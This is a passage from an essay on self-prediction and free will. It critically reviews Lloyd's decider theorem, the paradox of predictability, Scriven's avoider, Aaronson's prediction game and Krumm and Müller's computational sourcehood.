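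Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes can inspect a program's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, so a program could behave well on those inputs and badly on others. This is true of a verifier that only runs tests, but one that reads the code can prove a claim about every input at once, for example that a program that doubles an integer always returns an even number. The outsider who checks A's opacity has to work this way too, because she could watch A act any number of times without learning whether S has a proof of what A does.

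## A decision-maker that cannot foresee its own decision

A programmer has to add a diagonal step or a consistency clause to keep a proof system from settling what an agent does. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2012) argues that ordinary decision-makers need no such addition. He says that people and some machines can't in general know what they will decide until they have worked through the decision, and that this is why people feel free.

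### Lloyd's deciders

Lloyd defines a decider as anything that takes in the information it needs for a decision, processes it and outputs the result. A thermostat is a decider, and so is a dog choosing whether to fight or flee. He assumes that the laws of physics govern every decider and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. He considers only yes-or-no decisions. Each decider then corresponds to a program, d, that takes a problem's description, k, and returns yes or no, or runs forever without deciding.

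No program f can take any decider and any problem and correctly predict "yes", "no" or "no decision", because such a program would solve the halting problem. The usual proof applies here too, since a decider could run f on its own code and then do the opposite of what f predicts.

Adding randomness to the deciders doesn't help, and neither does letting f make mistakes. Lloyd cites work showing that any method must fail in some fraction of cases, although better methods can reduce that fraction.

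### Decisions with a deadline

Real decisions usually have a deadline. If the dog hasn't decided to flee by a certain point, it has to fight. Lloyd therefore gives each decider a maximum number of steps, which depends on the lengths of d and k, and counts silence at the deadline as a no. A program can now predict every decision by running the decider until the deadline. But Lloyd argues that no general method is always faster than this:

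1. Suppose f predicts every decision and always finishes before the deadline.
2. Build a decider, g, that takes the code of any decider, uses f to find out what that decider decides about its own code, and returns the opposite.
3. g does little more than run f, so it also meets the deadline.
4. When g considers its own code, f must return g's actual decision. But g returns the opposite of f's output, which is a contradiction.

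Lloyd concludes that any general method must sometimes take strictly longer than the deadline. That is slightly too strong, because g needs a little time to copy its input and reverse the answer. If f finished exactly at the deadline, g would miss it, its failure to answer would count as a no, and f could be right. The argument therefore shows only that a general method can't finish more than this small margin before the deadline in every case. Hartmanis and Stearns, whose method Lloyd adapts, also showed that g needs at most roughly the square of the time allowed.

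A decider that can simulate any program can also simulate itself. But as Lloyd puts it, "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." So if the decider reaches a decision, its simulation will eventually reach the same one, too late to be useful.

### From all deciders to one decision

The theorem supports Lloyd's claim that "no decider can know in general what her decision will be" unless she does at least as much work as deciding takes. But it doesn't imply his further conclusion that a decider can't know her decision beforehand without simulating the whole process.

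Any single decision, by one decider facing one problem, is computable. Of three tiny programs that print "yes", "no" and "no decision", one is correct, and it finishes almost immediately, so there is no minimum time for predicting the decision. The decider may have no way of knowing which program is correct, but the theorem doesn't show that.

A stronger version of the theorem applies to a single decider who can simulate any program. No method can determine, for every problem she might face, whether she will reach a decision. But this still doesn't identify any particular decision she can't foresee.

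The proof shows only that a given prediction method fails on a decider built around that method, like g. A person choosing lunch doesn't run a prediction program on her own code and reverse the output. A long decision process can also be predicted quickly, as with the program that counts to 10^100 and then returns 1. Lloyd writes elsewhere that predicting our decisions takes "on average" at least as much effort as making them, but his argument covers only the worst case.

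Lloyd's lunches are a good counterexample to the claim that a decision-maker cannot foresee its own decision. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew exactly what he would order. She did this without simulating his brain, presumably by remembering his earlier orders. He could have used the same evidence to foresee his own choice. Yet the website that published his talk *Theorem of Human Unpredictability* introduced it as explaining why "no decider is able to know" what decision they will make.

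Opacity to a proof system is a property of a single agent. Slepnev's argument shows that a particular sound system can't prove what a particular agent does, but the agent needs a special rule and an oracle. Lloyd's theorem requires neither, though it implies nothing about most individual decisions.

### The four questions

Lloyd's test for free will consists of four questions that a decider asks about itself. The table gives the answers that follow from his descriptions of three deciders.

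| Question | Thermostat | Smartphone operating system | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am I a decider? | yes | yes | yes |
| Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? | no | yes | yes |
| Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? | no | no | no |

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. The thermostat fails the third question because it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and can't model anything. It also can't take the test itself, so someone else has to answer for it.

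A smartphone's operating system decides which programs run and how much memory each program, including itself, gets. It can simulate other computers if someone adds memory whenever it runs out. With a fixed memory, it has a finite number of states, like the thermostat, so the halting argument doesn't strictly apply to it. When Lloyd wrote, operating systems couldn't answer general questions about their own decisions, but he saw no reason why programmers couldn't add that ability.

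Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. Whether that is true depends on what the fourth question means. His theorem rules out a general method for predicting every decision, but someone who always orders the same lunch can truthfully say she can predict that decision.

The test also can't detect cheating. A device could print "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions, and Lloyd says we wouldn't have to believe it. He accepts this because the test is meant to let a decider check its own sense of freedom, not to convince anyone else.

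### Explaining the feeling of freedom

Lloyd says that he doesn't aim to resolve the problem of free will. He claims that the unpredictability of our decisions gives us the impression that we have free will. Compatibilists can take his results as support for a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them as an explanation of why we have the illusion of it. He is less careful when he writes that the operating system seems to meet "all the criteria required for free will". Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, treat his argument as an account of why agents appear free that does little to establish whether they are.

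*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) explains the same feeling differently. It describes a Conscious Turing Machine, a simplified model of a mind with many processors and a small shared memory. At each clock tick, the processors compete to put one item into this memory, and the machine broadcasts the winning item to all of them. In the model, the machine is conscious only of what it broadcasts.

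Suppose this machine is playing chess. It broadcasts the question of which move to make, the processors suggest moves and work out their consequences, and the machine settles on one. Until then it doesn't know which move it will make, because the computation takes time. But it knows that it has several moves available and will make the one it judges best. Blum and Blum identify the feeling of free will with this conscious comparison of moves.

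They explicitly reject Lloyd's view that unpredictability produces the feeling, and instead attribute the feeling to recognising that there are choices and that selecting one will take more thought. This seems closer to the truth. A person can't predict when she will next hiccup, but hiccups don't feel free. And if Lloyd had noticed his habit at the restaurant, he could have predicted his order and still felt free to change it. Their explanation also works for a single decision, since it only requires that the machine hasn't found the answer yet, whether or not there is a quicker way to find it.

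Blum and Blum also claim that a deterministic machine can "rightly" believe it has free will. They define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has, so a machine that believed it had this ability would be wrong. But they define the exercise of free will as choosing the option that one believes has the greatest utility. The machine does this, so its belief is right only if it is about the exercise of free will. In an earlier paper, *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), they say they argue only for the machine's feeling of free will.

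Their account does distinguish between kinds of control. The machine's deliberation is no longer autonomous if an operator installs a processor whose items always win the competition. But a decision the machine makes under a threat of pain or death is still autonomous, because it is based on what the machine knows. This distinction resembles sourcehood and doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict the decision.

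### Probabilities for one's own options

A decider that can't be certain what it will do might still have an opinion about how likely each option is. Suppose a woman is deciding between tea and coffee. Philosophers disagree about whether she can believe, while she deliberates, that there is a 70% chance she will choose tea. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi said she can't; as Levi put it, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wlodek Rabinowicz, James Joyce and Alan Hájek disagreed. The dispute is about the options she is choosing between now, not choices she will make later.

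Rabinowicz distinguished two versions of the thesis. The weak version is that an agent doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any option she is choosing between. The strong version is that she doesn't assign any probabilities to her options. The weak version resembles opacity, except that it concerns what the agent is certain of rather than what can be proved.

Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that the weak version, as Rabinowicz worded it, is false. The strong version as worded implies the weak one, since an agent who assigns no probabilities doesn't assign 0 or 1. So if Levi is right, the strong version as worded is false too, and he needs to word the thesis differently to defend it.

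Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), groups the arguments for the thesis under agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory, and rejects them all. The betting argument starts from the idea that we can measure how strongly someone believes something by the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose someone offers the woman a bet that costs $90 and pays $100 if she drinks tea. She can accept, drink tea and make $10 whatever she believed beforehand, so her willingness to bet doesn't reveal how likely she thought she was to drink tea. But this may only show that betting is a bad way to measure this kind of belief, as a hot thermometer is for the temperature of a drop of water.

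The vacuity argument is that predicting a rational choice leaves nothing to choose. If the woman is certain that she will choose the best option, and knows that tea is best, then she is certain that she won't choose coffee. Tea is the only option left, so the advice to choose the best option rules nothing out. At most, this counts against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1 to her own choices. It gives no reason to avoid a probability of 70%.

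The strong version also conflicts with beliefs that seem reasonable. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is 90% confident that the second box is full if she takes only that box, and 10% confident that it is full if she takes both. If she is also 50% confident overall that it is full, then by the rules of probability she must be 50% confident that she will take only the second box. To avoid having a probability for her own action, she would have to give up one of those three probabilities.

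Some of the disagreement is about words. Yang Liu and Huw Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that the thesis holds if we define degrees of belief as Frank Ramsey did, by what an agent is disposed to do, but that we can easily extend the definition so that the thesis fails. They also argue that Joyce accepts much the same thesis under another name, the Evidential Autonomy Thesis, which allows a deliberating agent to set aside earlier evidence about what she will do.

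In a reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova describes the disputed view as a ban on taking predictions of your own action into account while you deliberate. Such a ban would still let you have those predictions. A man can know that he always orders chile rellenos without treating this as a reason to order them. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell raises a related claim, that even full information about a free agent who doesn't choose at random won't always let us predict what the agent does. Like Lloyd's theorem, this claim concerns whether prediction always succeeds, and it leaves open what the agent may believe.

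### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematical agents that assign probabilities to their own actions. Each agent has a list of possible "universes" and a weight for each one. A universe describes how both the agent and its surroundings behave, so it generates a whole history of actions and observations. After every action and observation, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. The weighted average of the universes' predictions gives a probability for each possible next action, which is the agent's self-model, and for each observation that might follow.

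These agents need a version of the weak thesis because the probability of an observation given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. This is undefined if the action has a probability of 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that no action ever has a probability of 0. A proof system has a similar problem with an action it has ruled out, except that every possible consequence of the action becomes provable rather than undefined.

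The strong thesis is false of these agents if the numbers in the self-model count as degrees of belief. But the basic agent ignores its self-model when it chooses, and compares only what it expects to follow from each action. So an agent can assign probabilities to its options without using them to decide. Other versions plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use the self-model to predict what they will do after that.

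If the list includes the true universe, with the agent in it, the agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, almost certainly converge to the truth as its history grows. An agent that follows a fixed rule can therefore become nearly certain of what it will do next, and still do it because it comes out best in the comparison.

This is consistent with Lloyd's theorem, because no ordinary program could run these agents. They use an oracle that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that use the same oracle. A program could ask whether its probability of returning 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, a borderline case where the oracle may give either answer.

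Meulemans and colleagues compare the oracle to a neural network trained on records of agents that interact and predict each other. Much like Lloyd's wife when she predicted his lunch, the network doesn't have to simulate the agents, so it always returns a prediction, though the prediction may be wrong.

An agent can predict itself accurately and still choose badly. Suppose it can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It gives 99% weight to a universe in which it takes the five and gets $5, and 1% to a universe in which it takes the ten and gets nothing. Taking the ten would be conclusive evidence that it is in the second universe, so it takes the five. Its prediction was right, and it never learns that the ten would have paid $10. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed rule of behaviour and any deterministic surroundings, some starting beliefs make an agent follow that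 rule. The mistake is much like the one caused by a spurious counterfactual, and the agent's small uncertainty about its own choice doesn't prevent it.

A forum post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, gives a human example. People who believe they can improve may work at it and succeed, while people who doubt it may never try, so either prediction can be self-fulfilling. The post suggests that an agent which knows itself well is really choosing between such predictions.

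Meulemans and colleagues also see their agents as a model of compatibilist free will. Only one future may be physically possible, but several actions are possible from the agent's point of view, because it is uncertain which universe it is in and which rule it follows. But this uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns about itself. If freedom depends on how uncertain the agent is, self-knowledge makes it less free. If any probability above 0 is enough to make an action possible, the agent is free only because its designers required every action to have a probability above 0.

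### A claimed limit on self-prediction

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that an agent can't in general work out how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. He considers chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an agent's initial error is ε, the error after t steps is at least Cεe^(λt), where C and λ are positive numbers that depend on the system. If the largest acceptable error is δ, no prediction can remain acceptable for longer than:

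T = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε))

The agent's actual prediction horizon is the longest time for which its prediction error stays within δ, whatever the starting state. Ganguly claims that no consistent reasoning system whose theorems a program could list can compute this horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. His proof sketch doesn't establish this.

In the sketch, Ganguly first appeals to the halting problem, arguing that the agent would have to check its predictions at every future time. But the formula already limits how far it has to look. Suppose errors double at each step, C is 1, the initial error is a millionth and the largest acceptable error is a tenth. The error reaches that limit after growing by a factor of 100,000, which takes fewer than 17 steps. To complete this proof, Ganguly would need to show how knowing the horizon would tell us whether some program halts, and the sketch doesn't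 include that step.

Ganguly then appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. He concludes that because the reasoning system can't prove its own consistency, it isn't guaranteed to verify that its predictions stay accurate at all times. But such a system can still prove many other general statements. PA, for example, proves that an empty loop never stops. Ganguly would have to show that the claim about accuracy implies the system's consistency. By his own formula, the accuracy claim is false if it covers all future times, and one starting state from which the prediction goes wrong refutes it.

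Ganguly also argues that because there are infinitely many possible agents, the statement must be true but unprovable for at least one of them. That doesn't follow either, since an infinite collection need not contain a member with a given property.

The claim itself may still be true. An agent has to work out C and λ and check infinitely many starting states, which could be impossible in some environments. For example, there might be an environment where the largest error after one step is exactly δ if a certain program runs forever, and slightly less if the program stops. Computing the horizon would then solve the halting problem. But an outsider computing the agent's horizon would face the same obstacle, so this wouldn't be a limit on self-knowledge in particular.

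## An agent that defies a prediction it is told

Lloyd's deciders may be unable to foresee their decisions because they haven't finished making them. Another person or machine might still foresee those decisions, but announcing a prediction can make it false. Suppose a computer in a deterministic world is given the world's laws, a complete description of the world's state, and as much speed as it needs. At 11:59 it must announce whether a woman will raise her hand at noon, and she has resolved to do the opposite of whatever it announces. Either announcement will be wrong, although the world allows only one future. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

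A lamp can defy a prediction just as the woman does. It has two buttons, marked "on" and "off". The computer has to press the button for the state it predicts, and the circuit lights the lamp at noon only if the computer has pressed "off". Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a similar device with a red and a blue bulb. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses a box with red and green lights and points out that Newton's laws obviously allow someone to build one on a table top. So a device can defy predictions without having a mind or breaking determinism. The lamp reverses its input just as the program D reversed the output of the supposed halting test.

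More information wouldn't help the computer announce a correct prediction. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, suppose that it makes a default prediction when it can't find a correct one. If the default is "off", everyone, including the computer, can work out that the lamp will light. But if the computer announced "on" instead, the lamp would stay off.

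They express the problem as an equation. Let P be the announced prediction and A the action. The prediction is correct if P = A, but the lamp makes A = not-P, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P. More generally, if the action depends on the announcement by some rule f, a correct announcement is a solution of P = f(P). There are four possible rules for a lamp with two buttons:

| Type of lamp | Someone presses "on" | Someone presses "off" | Correct announcements |
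|---|---|---|---|
| always on | on | on | "on" |
| always off | off | off | "off" |
| obedient | on | off | either |
| defiant | off | on | none |

Rummens and Cuypers expect that such equations generally have no solution, but three of the four rules here have one. With ten possible actions, the predictor has no correct announcement under about 35% of all possible rules. People may not follow each of these rules equally often, but the count gives no reason to think that announcing a prediction usually makes it false.

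Long predictions are harder to announce without making them false. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a man who reads a complete and correct book of his own life and still does everything it describes. Rummens and Cuypers reply that such a book could exist only if every prediction in it remained true after he read it, which would be an odd coincidence.

### MacKay and the clockwork brain

Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that even an agent with no wish to defy anyone need not accept a prediction of what it will choose. His argument is meant to hold even if the brain is as mechanical as clockwork. In a version from 1967, which Takács retells, a computer receives all the relevant facts about your brain without disturbing it, and calculates what you will do.

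A belief is a state of the brain, so if you came to believe the computer's description of your brain, your brain would change and the description would be out of date. The computer could prepare another description that allowed for this change and would be correct if you believed it. But this one would be wrong if you did not believe it, so you would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that no prediction of your choice would be correct both if you believed it and if you did not. He called your choice "logically indeterminate" until you make it.

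The argument works for a complete description of your brain, because such a description has to include whether you believe it. But it doesn't work for every prediction of a choice. For example, "You will order the chile rellenos" could have been correct about Lloyd whether or not he believed it.

Rummens and Cuypers object to MacKay's standard of truth. On their reading, he counts a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not anyone revealed it and whether or not the agent believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future human action would be true or false. That is hard to accept, because if someone writes in a hidden note that you will vote tomorrow, and you do vote, the prediction was true, even if reading it would have led you not to vote.

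Takács extends MacKay's case to an agent who reads a prediction of his decision on a monitor, and concludes that the agent can never predict what he will do. But the argument shows only that reading the prediction changes the agent's brain. If the changed brain leads to the same decision, the prediction was correct.

### Scriven's avoider

Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) starts from predictions that fail because people hear them, and argues that an agent can defy a prediction without being told it. An insurer that refuses to cover a driver reveals that it expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care. An agent with enough information can even work out a prediction that nobody has revealed.

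Scriven's theorem concerns an agent, usually called the avoider, who chooses rationally, cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about anything else at stake, knows all the predictor's information, and can work out its consequences in time. If this information implied that the avoider would take a certain action, the avoider would discover this and take another. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

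He thought this more serious than the familiar problem with announcing predictions, because a predictor can solve that one by keeping quiet, whereas here it can't make the prediction at all.

Scriven also considers several predictors at once. An avoider with n options can defeat at most n − 1 of them, because n predictors could each name a different option, and one of them would be right.

He claims that the avoider can defeat statistical predictions too. If the predictor expects an action r% of the time, the avoider takes it (100 − r)% of the time. This fails when r is 50, but the avoider can instead never take the action if r is at least 50 and always take it otherwise.

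Lewis and Richardson replied a year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that the theorem depends on a hidden premise about calculation. To predict the avoider, the predictor has to work through the avoider's reasoning, which includes working through the predictor's reasoning. The theorem assumes that both can have enough computing power to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to believe it.

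For example, suppose the predictor and the avoider each need at least one more step of calculation than the other uses. If the predictor can take more steps, it finishes and the avoider doesn't, so the prediction is correct. If the avoider can take more steps, the predictor runs out of steps and fails, but a more powerful predictor could have succeeded. The contest between the finite diagonal step and a faster predictor had the same structure.

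So for every predictor there may be an avoider it can't predict, but it doesn't follow that any single avoider is unpredictable to every predictor. Scriven could give the avoider unlimited time to finish calculating, but then the predictor could have unlimited time too. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true, both would calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson deny that anyone could do this even in principle.

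Their reply answers Scriven's version but doesn't apply to the lamp, which doesn't calculate the prediction because someone supplies it by pressing a button. Rummens and Cuypers therefore require the predictor to announce its prediction at a fixed time before the action, so the speed of calculation doesn't matter.

### What the paradox shows about determinism

Scriven wrote that if determinism means "inferential predictability in principle", his theorem proves it false. He preferred to define determinism as our ability to explain a choice afterwards. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused what complete information implies with what a predictor inside the world can deduce and announce. In a deterministic world, complete information implies what the avoider does.

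They accept determinism and, for the sake of argument, let the predictor know everything and calculate without limit. But they reject the inference that the world must then be predictable from inside. The initial state of the world fixes both the announcement, P, and the action, A. An observer outside the world only has to name A, while a predictor inside it also needs P to equal A, which determinism doesn't guarantee. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have almost no effect on its orbit.

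Ismael also keeps determinism, but denies that a predictor inside the world can know enough to foresee everything. In Newtonian physics, any collection of past events leaves the future open unless we add that nothing else exists that could interfere, and the predictor can't learn that by collecting more facts. In Einstein's special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so tomorrow's events may depend on influences that can't have reached the predictor by today.

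This explains why determinism doesn't imply that a perfect predictor could exist, but the computer in front of the lamp doesn't fail from ignorance. It can know that the lamp will light if it presses "off" and still have no correct button to press. Ismael accepts this and adds a second explanation, that the prediction interferes with the event. That explanation is enough for the lamp. Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox is worse than philosophers have realised and that the existing solutions are inadequate.

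Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács summarises and defends, still assumes determinism and perfect knowledge, but denies that even an observer outside the world could predict everything. If the observer uses a method of calculation that an agent inside the world can also carry out, the agent can apply it to itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. Gijsbers derives this from Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem.

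In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Rummens accepts the example but denies that it explains every case. Once we know which button the computer will press, nothing about the lamp is undecidable. Rummens also concedes that the powers of an outside predictor are so poorly defined that it may be best to abandon the idea of such a predictor.

Gijsbers's argument has a limit like the one Lewis and Richardson found in Scriven's. If an agent runs a particular method on itself and reverses the answer, an observer can run the same method, reverse the answer and be right. Although each method fails on some agent, no agent has to defeat them all. Takács therefore goes too far in concluding that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, since anyone can predict a lamp that is always on.

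*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) takes the opposite view, arguing that the paradox implies nothing about whether deterministic systems are predictable. That seems right about what an observer could calculate, but the paradox still limits what a predictor can truthfully announce to the agent.

### A prediction in a sealed envelope

The computer can get round this limit by keeping its prediction secret. It prints "on", seals the paper in an envelope and presses "off". The lamp lights at noon, so the sealed prediction is correct. In an example from Takács, the predictor posts a letter saying how a man named Jacob will vote. Jacob can't defy the prediction because he reads the letter only after voting.

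Even if a prediction is kept secret, the person it is about may work it out if the predictor acts on it, as Scriven's insurance agent did. Rummens adds that acting on a prediction may itself change what that person does.

So you can be able to defy a prediction announced to you even if someone has a correct sealed prediction of every choice you make. Rummens and Cuypers don't think unpredictability is either necessary or sufficient for freedom. A machine can defy predictions without being free. And if someone predicts that you will help your neighbour fix a shed, and you see no reason not to, you don't lose your freedom by helping.

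They suggest that a more selective ability, which they call "take-it-or-leave-it control", may matter. A person with this control may go along with most predictions but reject one when she learns that the predictor is trying to manipulate her. A deterministic mechanism could do this, but the defiant lamp couldn't, because it rejects every prediction. Their paper leaves open whether this ability is part of free will.

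Ismael thinks that our ability to override any prediction we hear explains our sense of freedom better than Lloyd's theorem does. Even if someone found a quick way to predict our decisions, we could still learn the result and do something else.

She also compares a decision to answering the question "What answer is this screen about to display?" Any answer is correct, because displaying it makes it true. Similarly, when you make a decision, you can't be wrong about what you've decided, although you may fail to carry it out. You can therefore choose your answer for its consequences, while the computer facing the lamp has no correct answer to choose.

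### Aaronson's prediction game

Scott Aaronson's prediction game tests predictions that the agent doesn't see. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes it as a variation on the Turing test. Someone questions a person and a computer model of that person's brain, and tries to tell which is which. If the model reproduces the person's answers by a deterministic process, the person fails this test of freedom. Aaronson measures how unpredictable the answers are by the length of the shortest program that reproduces them.

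Being able to defy announcements does not help here. Given the same button presses, a model of the defiant lamp would produce the same results, and its program would be only a line or two long.

Building a model of a person might be much harder. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so a brain scan can't capture everything. The missing details matter only if they affect decisions. If the brain works mostly by classical physics, the model could still predict most of the person's decisions.

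Aaronson doesn't think ordinary chance would be enough for freedom. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can give the probability that it decays in the next hour, and few people would call the atom free. In a 2013 essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson proposed that the kind of freedom he had in mind would need physical uncertainty that nobody could describe even with probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

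He looked for this uncertainty in the initial state of the universe. Some details of that state might affect a decision without anyone having measured them beforehand. Scientific American quotes him calling these aspects "fresh". Each decision would reveal something new about how the universe began. Deterministic laws can be used to calculate backwards as well as forwards, so the article suggests we could equally say the decision fixes the initial state.

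The proposal depends on whether such details affect decisions, which is a question about the brain. It also needs an argument that predictability threatens freedom, and Aaronson granted in his talk that being predictable doesn't mean being unfree. The article gives the example of a toddler who answers "no" to everything. A tiny program could reproduce the answers, but the toddler is saying "no" in order to exercise free will.

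### How defiance differs from opacity

The defiant lamp is transparent to PA if the computer is an ordinary program that finishes, because PA then proves which button the computer presses and how the lamp responds. A correct prediction therefore exists, and the only difficulty is announcing it to the lamp.

The computer can seal a correct prediction of the lamp in an envelope, but nobody can hide a proof in S from the oracle that Slepnev's agent consults. If S is sound, it contains no proof of what the agent will do. A proof in a stronger system can serve as a sealed prediction, because the agent never looks at it.

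Rummens and Cuypers's explanation of the lamp therefore doesn't explain opacity. They say the problem arises because the prediction is a physical event that affects what happens later. But a proof in S affects Slepnev's agent through an imaginary oracle, even if no one ever writes the proof down.

In 1950, Karl Popper tried to derive a limit on physical prediction from Gödel's theorems. He suggested that a computer can't foresee whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that we could build a computer that answers any mathematical question with an error message, and its response would be easy to foresee. An unprovable statement makes an action unprovable only if the action depends on the statement, and Slepnev's design ensures that it does.

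Aaronson's uncertainty differs from opacity because it comes from a missing physical fact. A program might read one of his unmeasured quantum details as a 0 or a 1, and take action 1 if it reads a 1. S can't prove from the code alone what the program does, but once we add the value it reads, the proof takes a line or two. No such fact is missing for Slepnev's agent. Anyone who assumes that S is sound can be certain what the agent will do, whereas Aaronson's proposal requires a choice whose probabilities nobody could give.

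## A process that can be predicted only by copying it

In Aaronson's prediction game, the model of a person's brain can produce her answers by any method, as long as they are correct. Other authors care about what a successful model would have to do. Some processes seem to have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to run the process itself or something very much like it. These authors connect free will with the lack of a shortcut.

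### Computational irreducibility

Astronomers can calculate a planet's orbit from a few equations without following the molecules inside the planet. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes cannot be simplified this way, and called them computationally irreducible. His examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule gives every cell a new colour based on its current colour and its neighbours' colours.

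Some of these rules have shortcuts. Suppose a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. If we start with a single black cell, after 1,024 steps exactly two cells are black, one 1,024 places to the left of the start and the other 1,024 places to the right. Anyone who knows the pattern can skip the steps in between. For other rules, nobody knows a method much faster than working through every step.

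Wolfram gave no exact definition of irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye later proposed that a function f is irreducible if every efficient program that computes f(n) must also compute, more or less, f(1) through f(n − 1). Krumm and Müller point out that it is unclear how many functions meet this condition.

Wolfram suspected that human brains are irreducible and that this is why our will appears free. Irreducibility is a property of a single process, so his suggestion would fill the gap in Lloyd's argument, which doesn't show that any particular decision is hard to predict. But nobody has proved that brains are irreducible. Selmer Bringsjord objected that even if irreducibility explains why our will appears free, it doesn't show that our will is free.

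### John the cook

Krumm and Müller wanted a computational idea that bears on whether an agent is free, not only on whether it seems free. They imagine a cook named John who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, scientists scan his brain and apartment, load the data into a computer and lock the computer in a safe. Physics is deterministic in this story, and the computer correctly predicts that John will make the omelette.

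The scientists might then tell John that his choice followed from the state of his apartment the night before, and that his memories that morning had no effect on it. They could say this whether the computer finished before or after breakfast. Krumm and Müller argue that the prediction threatens John's freedom equally in both cases or in neither, so its speed is irrelevant. Wolfram's and Lloyd's explanations both depend on speed.

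Krumm and Müller think the important question is whether the computer had to represent John's memories and feelings to get the right answer. If it could have reached the answer by unrelated means, John has reason to worry that his thoughts weren't needed. But every successful predictor might have to go through counterparts of those thoughts. In that case, if we identify John with the pattern of his thoughts rather than the matter in his brain, the computer in the safe contains a second John, and John is the source of the choice in both places. Krumm and Müller call this computational sourcehood.

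They offer the thought experiment as motivation and don't claim to have made its philosophy rigorous. One difficulty is that the thought experiment makes John's status depend on what other computers could do. If a mathematician discovered an unrelated way to calculate John's breakfasts, his thoughts would no longer count as the source of his choices, even though nothing about John had changed.

Lloyd's lunches are less of a problem for computational sourcehood, which concerns predictors that get the process right on every input. His wife predicted his order from his earlier orders, without copying his thoughts, but she couldn't have said what he would order at every restaurant.

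The idea also applies to things nobody would call free, since a cellular automaton could be the source of its own next row. The revised version of the paper, *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023), appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Entropy*. It mostly replaces "free will" with "free agency" because it studies only sourcehood, not conscious deliberation, praise or blame.

### A formal definition of copying

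To make the question exact, Krumm and Müller treat John as a Turing machine, T, whose input, x, is the state of his brain and apartment. The computer in the safe is a universal Turing machine, U. It takes a description of any machine, p_T, together with an input, and gives the output that the machine would give:

U(p_T, x) = T(x)

The configuration of T after t steps, C_T(x, t), is a complete record of the contents of its tapes, the positions of its heads and its internal state.

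Textbook universal machines copy T in a straightforward way. One designed by Hennie keeps T's rules and T's tape on its own tape. In each cycle it notes T's state and the symbol T is reading, looks up the rule for that combination and updates the copied tape. After every cycle, anyone can read T's configuration from U's:

C_T(x, t) = φ(C_U(p_T x, τ(t)))

Here τ(t) is the number of steps U takes to complete t cycles, and φ is the function that does the reading.

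Krumm and Müller turn this into a general definition. They first choose a set of "simple" functions. A machine T′ simulates T if one of these functions, φ, extracts T's whole run from the run of T′. When we apply φ to each configuration of T′ in turn, it must return either the next configuration of T or nothing. The same φ has to work for every input, but there is no limit on how long T′ can take.

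A universal machine need not simulate every other machine in this sense. Consider a wasteful machine that takes an input of n symbols, calculates the 2^n-th prime number and then stops without any output. We can modify a textbook universal machine to stop at once when given this machine's description. The modified machine is still universal, because it gives the correct output, but it hasn't simulated the wasteful machine. By adding unused internal states to the wasteful machine, we get infinitely many such exceptions.

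Krumm and Müller therefore weaken the conjecture. They propose that every universal machine simulates a "sufficiently diverse" infinite set of machines, and that a program can compute from T's description how to read T's configurations. They don't define "sufficiently diverse" exactly, but they mean it to exclude a set of only minor variants of one machine.

### A clock and a cipher

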